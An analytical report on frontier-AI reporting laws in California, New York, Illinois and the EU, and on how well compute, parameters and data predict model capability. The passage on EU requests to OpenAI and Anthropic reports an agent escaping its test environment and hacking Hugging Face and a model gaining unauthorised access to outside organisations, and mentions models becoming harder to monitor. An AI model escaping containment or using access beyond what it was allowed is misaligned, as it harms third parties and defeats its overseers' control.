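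California's count is still looser than the EU's because it doesn't mention merged models or the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private training text for it. The EU's cumulative count is 1.1 × 10^26, while California's is 9 × 10^25, unless a court decides that the list of what the total "shall include" is open-ended. SB 53 provides no method for estimating compute and sets no permitted margin of error. It also doesn't specify whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, which the federal proposal had specified.

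A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A company can therefore be covered from the first day of a training run, but it does not have to notify the state at that point. The definition refers to compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not covered.

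Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million shortly before passing the bill, although the governor's expert group on frontier AI had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The group reasoned that small companies can develop influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

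### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every report must contain:

1. the developer's website;
2. a way for people to contact the developer;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces;
6. its intended uses;
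7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of:

1. their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
4. other steps they took to follow their own safety framework.

None of the eleven items is a compute figure, a parameter count or a data size, and the developer doesn't have to state that the model is above 10^26 operations. A reader can't safely infer this from the existence of a report, because developers may publish similar documents about smaller models and SB 53 accepts an ordinary system card or model card that contains the required items. The European Commission, by contrast, receives a compute estimate to two significant figures when a model passes the EU threshold.

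Only the results of the risk assessments are likely to include measurements of capability. They cover a narrow set of abilities, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

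Developers choose their own tests. A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could probably summarise a test of biological knowledge as "below our risk threshold" and leave out the score. The EU's Model Report, by contrast, must include all the relevant results.

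A large developer must also publish its safety framework, which describes how it handles ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require the developer to define any trigger in terms of compute, though it could choose to test a model each time training compute doubles and say so in the framework.

### Confidential summaries and redactions

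Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so these summaries can reach the state earlier than the transparency report. The Assembly committee's analysis gives this earlier notice as the reason for the duty, since the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

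An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal use public. The final law makes the summaries confidential, exempts them from the California Public Records Act, and requires the office to restrict access to staff who need the information. The law doesn't prescribe what a summary contains, so a developer could mention the size of a model or its training run but doesn't have to.

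A developer may redact whatever is necessary from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

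### Why the law omits the figures

The committee's analysis does not explain why SB 53 leaves out compute, parameters and data size. Its full list of what late amendments removed or weakened includes independent audits, larger penalties and the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered, but not these figures. The summaries of earlier versions on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page don't mention them either. So the figures were probably never in the bill, and the most likely explanations are in the bill's origins.

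In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reports that critics also feared a threshold nobody could update would eventually capture routine development while missing small models trained by more efficient methods. Newsom then appointed the expert group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

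The Assembly committee quotes passages from the policy report that give model size and dataset size as possible criteria for deciding which models to regulate, citing Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which lists both. The quoted passages on disclosure focus mainly on risks, what developers do to reduce them and how they justify their safety decisions. SB 53 similarly uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, and requires disclosures about safety.

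Companies also found SB 53 easier to accept because it resembled what they were already doing. Anthropic supported it because it relied on disclosure rather than the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates", and because it would formalise the safety frameworks and system cards that Anthropic and several competitors already published. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise finds that much of the law codifies practices that major companies claim to follow. A duty to disclose parameter counts or training compute would have been new, because leading developers seldom publish them.

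It would also have met strong opposition over trade secrets. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that developers should not have to disclose confidential information at all, even with a right to redact it. They were objecting to a bill that did not require training figures. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* raises the same concern about the law as passed.

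A more principled defence of the omission is that lists of technical facts go out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A legislator writing in 2020, for example, might have required only the total parameter count, which is not enough for a mixture-of-experts model.

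### The case for including them

The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A parameter count fits that description better than a summary of a risk assessment, whose meaning depends on the tests a company chose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law's purpose is to generate more evidence about AI risks for future policy. Records of how models' abilities relate to their training would be part of that evidence, even if a single record can't predict much.

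The figures would also let outsiders check which developers are covered. If a developer declared 300 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens, the 6ND shortcut would give 1.08 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold. Without these numbers, outsiders have to make a much rougher estimate from the hardware.

Trade secrets are a strong argument against publishing the figures but a weaker one against filing them confidentially. Developers already file their summaries on internal use this way, and the Office of Emergency Services has a channel for such material and a duty to protect it. But the trade associations doubted that the office could keep even the summaries safe from criminals and foreign governments, and precise training figures for unreleased models would be a more attractive target. Filing after release, with figures rounded to two digits as on the EU's form, would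 reduce the risk, but the figures would arrive too late for an early forecast.

### The yearly review of definitions

Figures are most clearly needed for the review of SB 53's definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass another law to change the threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, much as the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act.

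The department must consider five things:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that they will be covered;
- how simple it is to determine who is covered;
- whether parties other than the developer can verify it.

These criteria conflict. A developer can plan its training compute in advance, but outsiders usually can't verify it. Outsiders can test a released model on a benchmark, but nobody knows the exact score before training. Revenue is easy to determine early and, for listed companies, easy to verify, but it has little connection with what a model can do. A compute rule that also required developers to disclose the inputs to the calculation would satisfy more of the criteria than compute alone.

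The Assembly committee expected that better training methods might reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. It therefore let the department recommend criteria based on capabilities instead of, or in addition to, compute. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) commented on the draft of the policy report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warning that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. In a summary of its comments, LawAI recommended using compute as an initial filter, complemented by capability evaluations. It also wanted lawmakers to give whoever updates a threshold the information and expertise to do it well.

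SB 53 does not let the California Department of Technology demand information from developers. Until 1 June 2026, the department took comments on the three definitions through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information, so a developer that considers its training compute a trade secret could not have reported it there. Unless the department has other sources, it will have to use published figures and outside estimates to judge whether 10^26 is still the right number.

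The department seems not to have released any draft or early findings. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a tracker of reports due to the legislature, listed none as filed.

In November 2026, Governor Newsom's office published recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted a new group of experts. The recommendations would replace company-written standards with state ones, require independent testing at every stage from training to release, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Most of these changes would need new legislation. The main proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) don't include a duty to report compute, parameters or data. Independent testers who worked with a developer during training might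 see these figures anyway, and would at least produce capability results before release.

### AB 2013 and the amount of training data

Another California law, AB 2013, does require developers to disclose how much training data they used. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems and services that are available to Californians and that the developer released or substantially modified in 2022 or later. AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers many companies that SB 53 does not.

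The developer must post documentation about its training data on its website, including a high-level summary of the datasets. The summary must include the number of data points, but the developer may give general ranges, and may use estimates for datasets that keep changing. It must also describe the types of data points, the sources or owners of the datasets, any cleaning or other processing, and the period in which the data were collected. Other required items concern copyright, personal information, licensing and synthetic data. The summary does not have to include the model's parameter count or training compute.

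AB 2013 doesn't specify the ranges, so a developer could pick one wider than those in the EU's public template, or give a lower bound such as "more than a billion". The developer could also count documents or images instead of tokens, and doesn't have to separate the data for the main training run from the data for fine-tuning.

A forecaster would also have trouble because the law applies to a "system or service", which may contain several models. If a chatbot sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, one document could cover the training data of both. SB 53's transparency report covers a single model, so a reader with both documents might still be unable to match the data to the risk results.

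### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially a different kind of law from California's but ended up similar to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

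The bill as introduced, posted on the New York State Senate website, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and compute costing over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute the distilled model itself used. This would have closed the gap in the EU rules, which don't count the compute used to train the parent model.

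The amendment, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, repealed the original text and replaced it. It has no cost test and no clause on distillation. Its definition of a frontier model, its $500 million revenue line, its seven basic report items and its four additional summaries are the same as California's. New York therefore doesn't require a compute figure, a parameter count or a data size either. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and differs from SB 53 mainly in these respects:

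| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Serious safety incidents | report within 15 days | report within 72 hours |
| Registration | none | large developers file a statement of identity, ownership and contacts |
| List of covered companies | none | the state publishes the large developers that have filed |
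| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to add reporting duties | none for training facts | a state office may consider them and make rules |

Any company on the published list should have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is information California's law doesn't provide. The list won't show which of the company's models passed the threshold or by how much, so it will help with enforcement but be almost no use for forecasting.

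The rule-making power could matter more, because New York could try to use it to require compute, parameter and token counts, while California would need a new statute. New York's new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may consider further reporting or publication duties if they would promote safety and transparency. The statute's non-exhaustive examples are information after an incident, plans for sharing protocols, and sending safety frameworks to the office. A developer might object in court that these examples all concern safety practices and that training figures are a different kind of information.

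### Illinois and other states

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It is the first of the three laws to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that California's legislature had removed from SB 53 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also requires a transparency report whose contents closely follow California's, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to write a safety framework or have an audit until a year later.

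The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. It might have to look at training records, for example to confirm which models are above the threshold, but that wouldn't put the figures in the public report.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together are a national standard in practice, because developers of frontier models operate in all three states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also emphasize published safety frameworks. If more states copy California's list of report items, their laws will have the same omissions.

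### Federal measures

The federal government has spent more effort on limiting state AI laws than on writing its own reporting rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned in January that the RAISE Act could face a challenge from the department. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and none of the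 three states' laws has been repealed.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come closest of the bills before Congress to collecting what a forecaster needs. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. On request, they would also have to hand over material, which could include training data, detailed information on training and architecture, and model weights, from which officials could count the parameters. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill, and no federal duty to report training compute, parameters or data seems to have taken effect by early December 2026. In November, Newsom's office was still describing the federal approach as mainly voluntary.

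SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with any federal ones that suit SB 53's purposes. Developers could also follow federal rules on reporting safety incidents instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services found the federal rules at least as strict. If a federal law displaced SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, forecasters would lose no required training figures unless it also displaced AB 2013, in which case they would lose the data ranges.

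## The rules in use during 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Until then, the AI Office could ask a provider for its parameter count or training compute, but it couldn't fine a company that refused. The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after that date. The Commission hasn't published the questions, so the public doesn't know whether they covered compute, parameters or the amount of training data.

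### What the Commission can demand

The EU AI Act's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that providers keep under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, under Article 55. The Commission can also request any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

That condition probably allows the Commission to request some of the figures missing from the documentation form. Compute determines whether the extra duties apply, so the Commission could justify asking for active parameters and training tokens to check a developer's declared compute total. Asking for the losses of a developer's small test models would be harder to justify, because hardly any duty in the Act depends on them.

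Article 91 also lets the scientific panel ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, but it doesn't have to concern the provider's compliance. Since the panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, it might have better grounds than the Commission for requesting data that help to predict them.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or the scientific panel has issued an alert. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order changes under Article 93 and, in extreme cases, take the model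 off the EU market.

The Commission has no direct power under the Act to inspect premises, conduct interviews or take statements, although it has such powers over large online platforms. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes one exception, for cases in which the Commission acts as a market surveillance authority, the body that normally polices products. This exception could matter because the AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. But it is unclear how much access the exception would give to the records of a training run. Without that access, officials who doubted a compute figure would have to rely on documents from the company that declared it.

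Each request must warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Commentators disagree about the maximum. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* on the German site KIberblick, applies the general ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million for failing to comply with a request. Christoph's figures match the fines that another article of the Act sets for misleading national authorities, so Cornelißen is almost certainly right. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million by Cornelißen's figures and €200 million by Christoph's.

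### The first requests for information

Press reports date the first requests to 24 August, 26 August or 1 September. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the AI Office sent them on Monday 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The 1 September date comes from an AFP report, The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, and is the day the Commission confirmed the requests to the wider press.

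The Commission says "more than 30" companies received information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the US, Europe and Asia. AFP applies the number to all the requests, and Euractiv only to those about copyright. Both can be right if nearly every recipient got the copyright questions and a smaller group also got questions about safety and security. That would fit Mätzler's account that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Commission hasn't said how large that group is.

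Virkkunen said the Commission's security questions covered how developers protect their models and buildings so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

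A developer could answer all of these without giving any figures for a training run. Borak reports that a spokesman also mentioned how companies train their models. That might include parameters and tokens, but it more likely means the sources of the data, because so much of the exercise concerned copyright.

Mätzler provides a better reason to think that compute came up. Judging by the requests, the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose models and for systemic risk, and to have drafted their documentation. Providers usually check by estimating training compute. But unless the AI Office asked for the estimate, a provider could have replied only that its model was below 10^25 FLOP.

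If a provider doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one. AFP calls the requests a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. The Commission seems not to have announced any fines under these powers by early December 2026.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission didn't name the recipients of the August requests. Virkkunen said some providers had received none because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, adds that the requests went mainly to companies outside that dialogue.

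In an FAQ, the European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, before and after August. It had been receiving information this way since 2025, so the developers of the most capable models may have given the AI Office their training figures without a formal request. Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the Office of their compute in any case.

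In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. After these incidents, the AI Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests, according to a 14 October Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen listed the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August questions covered the same subjects, and it isn't clear whether the two companies received theirs then or later. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

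By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, who cites a report in the news outlet Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Compute and parameter counts would hardly have helped answer such questions. A regulator that wants to know why an agent left its test environment needs logs and a description of the safeguards. The incidents therefore gave the AI Office good reason to use its powers, but little reason to start by requesting scaling-law inputs such as these.

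The EU has also begun to measure capability directly. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

### How forthcoming the providers were

In March 2026, before enforcement began, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming with information but larger ones were hesitant, even about the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The hesitant companies are also the most likely to have models above 10^25 FLOP.

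Several groups had already complained about missing summaries. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article published by Tech Policy Press, found no summaries from leading developers and named OpenAI, Google and xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three companies that had signed the Code of Practice, which committed them to publishing a summary, and had then released new models without an adequate one.

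Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* attributes the gap mainly to the later deadline for models released before August 2025, rather than to defiance. That deadline explains the missing summaries for older models, but not for Anthropic's Fable 5, a 2026 model that Maynard lists among those without a summary on the EU template.

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral AI, which were among the absent companies, have each since published at least one summary on the template. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has now found 80 summaries, compared with the 39 it assessed in August, but its count of missing summaries rose from 20 to 46 over the same period. Published summaries therefore fell from about 66% of the combined total to about 63%. Enforcement may have prompted some companies to publish, but the lab also seems to have searched more widely, and its figures don't show that compliance improved.

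### Staff for checking technical claims

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can also draw on the 60-member scientific panel. The office's Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, supports its model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

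Before enforcement started, Christoph considered the office significantly under-resourced and thought independent experts who can evaluate frontier models were even scarcer. Christoph cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the current safety unit, though the two numbers may not cover quite the same work. Pour Demain was also among the groups that asked EU leaders in November to build capacity for verifying declared compute.

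One analyst can check whether a declared compute figure is plausible. If a provider declares 200 billion active parameters, 20 trillion training tokens and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the analyst can use the 6ND shortcut (6 × parameters × tokens) to confirm that the three numbers agree. But a provider that understated its tokens and its compute by the same factor would also pass this test. To catch it, the AI Office would need independent evidence, such as cloud invoices, chip purchase records or electricity bills, and staff who can interpret them.

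Employees could supply some of that evidence. The AI Office has a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers and a complaints channel for companies that build on their models. An engineer who saw that their company had left a reinforcement-learning stage out of its total could report it through the whistleblower tool.

A cybersecurity background suits the questions the AI Office has asked so far. Predicting capability would need different skills, because it involves fitting curves to results from many developers and judging how far to trust them. The office may need the same people for its new duties. It now supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and products from companies that train their own models.

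### What developers publish

Outsiders have to work with much less. The table compares the public training-data summaries for three models, one closed and two with open weights.

| Model | Training compute | Total parameters | Active parameters | Text data | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (closed) | no field | no field | no field | over 10 trillion tokens | no compute estimate |
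| Mistral AI's Ministral 3 3B (open weights) | no field | about 3 billion, from the name | no field | over 10 trillion tokens | at least 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Apertus 1.5 from the Swiss National AI Institute (open weights) | no field | 8 or 70 billion, from the names | no field | 17 trillion tokens | 8.2 × 10^23 or 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

The calculations assume that each model processed all the text once and used all its parameters on every token. If Mistral AI copied part of the small model from a larger one, some of the text might have been used to train only the larger model, in which case the estimate for the small model would be too high.

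GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, is very probably above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a reader can't derive that from the size range in the summary. A main training run on 10 trillion tokens passes the threshold only if the model has more than about 167 billion active parameters.

Other developers have described their data only in prose. Maynard paraphrases a typical model card as describing a proprietary mix of public information, licensed data and data that the company's own teams generated. These descriptions give no amounts, and each company words them differently, so readers can't use them to compare models. Readers can at least compare size ranges, even if most large models fall in the same one.

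### The trade-secret argument

Developers have commercial reasons to withhold these numbers. A rival that knew how many active parameters a model has could estimate fairly well what each answer costs to produce, then compare that with the price to work out the profit margin. If the rival also knew the number of training tokens, it could work out the training compute budget and how the developer split it between model size and data. Developers find a good split through expensive series of test runs, and the rival could skip some of them.

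The Act partly reflects this argument. Under Recital 107, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, authorities are to take "due account" of trade secrets in the public summary of training content. Open Future objects that the template for this summary went too far in protecting them. It had proposed a version with precise figures for the size, composition and origin of datasets, and argues that broad ranges are too ambiguous to hold providers accountable.

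The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for a new model and for the exact mixture of data. It is weaker for the total number of tokens, because a rival can't learn from that figure which texts the developer chose or how it filtered them. The argument also weakens as a model ages, since a competitor gains little from knowing the training budget of a model that newer ones have surpassed.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator answers most of the objection. The Act's confidentiality rules bind the Commission and the national authorities, as Orrick points out, and a rival can't read a file that only they hold. The Commission is also working out who may see such files during an investigation. It consulted on procedural rules in March and April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). *EU draft lets AI Office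 restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which a company could consult the Commission's file only through outside advisers. If the file contained a competitor's training figures, the company's own engineers presumably wouldn't see them.

Developers can reply that legal confidentiality doesn't prevent theft. A single office holding the training figures of every large developer would attract hackers, and California's trade associations raised the same worry about far less detailed summaries. The risk grows with the number of people who have access, which could include members of the scientific panel. But the Commission can already demand access to models and their source code, which would be worth more to a thief than a parameter count, so it would be odd to withhold the count because of this risk.

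Because the figures are confidential, academic researchers can't use them to test whether one formula works across companies, and the public can't check the AI Office's conclusions. Publishing a model's figures once a newer model has replaced it would allow much of this work at little commercial cost, but neither the Act nor the Code of Practice requires it.

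## How well compute, parameters and data predict capability

Developers can often forecast some of a large model's results from their own small training runs. An outsider's forecast from compute, parameters and data is much rougher, because developers get very different performance from the same amount of compute. Formulas fitted to existing models also go out of date as training methods improve.

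### Forecasts within one company

The best-known early forecast concerned GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss shortly after the training run began. It fitted a curve to smaller models that it had trained by the same method with up to 10,000 times less compute:

L = a × C^b + c

Here c is the part of the loss that no model can remove. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. It calls the forecast highly accurate but gives no error figure.

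OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well its smaller models did on them. These models used up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, and they were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

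For this forecast, OpenAI used only problems that every smaller model solved at least once in many attempts, because it couldn't estimate success rates close to zero. The method therefore can't forecast abilities that the smaller models lack entirely, which are the ones a regulator would most want to be warned about.

Both forecasts worked because OpenAI kept its training method the same. Like the constants in the scaling law, a, b and c apply only to models trained in much the same way. Outsiders could not repeat the forecasts because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset.

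In 2025, Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law with the same form as OpenAI's formula for coding. They also give a version for different ratios of tokens to parameters, and another for coding tests in which the model gets several attempts.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network that predicts a model's accuracy better than a fixed formula does. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, and it also worked for model families it had not been trained on. But it uses a model's scores from earlier in training and the model's loss on individual tokens, so a regulator would need records from the training run, not just the totals on a form.

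### Forecasts across companies

In 2024 David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, fitted curves relating benchmark scores to training compute, using public models from several developers. He found forecasting especially hard before models reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Until then, weak models and somewhat better ones all score close to guessing.

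Owen's method put all developers on one curve even though some use compute more efficiently than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, allowed for those differences. They collected benchmark scores for 77 base models, which have been through only the main training run, from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained in a similar way, such as Meta's Llama 2. One measure of general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and within each family it rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

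S = θ × log C + ν

S is the general ability, and θ and ν take different values for each family.

To test their formulas, Ruan and colleagues fitted them to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted how 30 larger models would do on harder tasks. Predictions from benchmark scores had much smaller errors than predictions from training compute. In May 2024, the team published forecasts for models that didn't yet exist, and these matched later models' results well, including those of Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents from those of weaker models, without knowing GPT-4's compute.

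To use this method, a regulator needs either the model's own benchmark scores, which don't exist before training, or the values of θ and ν for its family. To estimate θ and ν, the regulator needs compute figures and test results for several smaller models from the same developer. Neither the EU's documentation form nor the state laws require this information.

When some of a model's test scores are known, the others are fairly easy to estimate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of the known scores of 84 models and predicted them from the rest. For the median model, the typical error was 7.6% of the true score, so a true score of 50 might be predicted as 46 or 54.

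Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, studied a case closer to that of a regulator who has only facts about a model's training. They gathered the parameter counts, token counts, and details of architecture and data for 92 open base models, and used these to predict the scores of models they had held back. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of their tests. The first error column shows the result of guessing the median score of the other models.

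| Test | Guessing the median | Parameters and tokens | With architecture and data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects, with five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

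Knowing a model's parameter and token counts removed about two-thirds of the error in predicting its MMLU score, but less than a third for HumanEval. Programming scores depended more on the makeup of the training data, particularly the share of code. Models trained on more than about 20% to 25% code did better at programming and worse on several language tests. The EU form doesn't require providers to report the share of code.

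Where developers had not documented their mix of training data, Liu and colleagues estimated it from text the models generated. They had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and sorted them into categories such as web text, books and code. For models whose data they knew, the estimated share of web text correlated closely with the true share (0.92, where 1 is a perfect match). The AI Office could try this on a base model, but it would probably work less well on a finished chatbot because later training changes its writing style.

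A regulator's prediction errors for a new frontier model would probably be larger than those in the table. Liu and colleagues' method works only within the range of the models it was trained on, which goes up to about 100 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues also left out mixture-of-experts models and models with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after the main training run.

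### How much compute explains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and calculated training compute from parameter and token counts with the 6ND shortcut. Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. The rest came from the developer's methods, general progress over time and features of the individual model.

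One study found that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. But developers vary widely in efficiency. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from synthetic training data, since the 6ND shortcut for estimating training compute doesn't count the compute used to generate that data.

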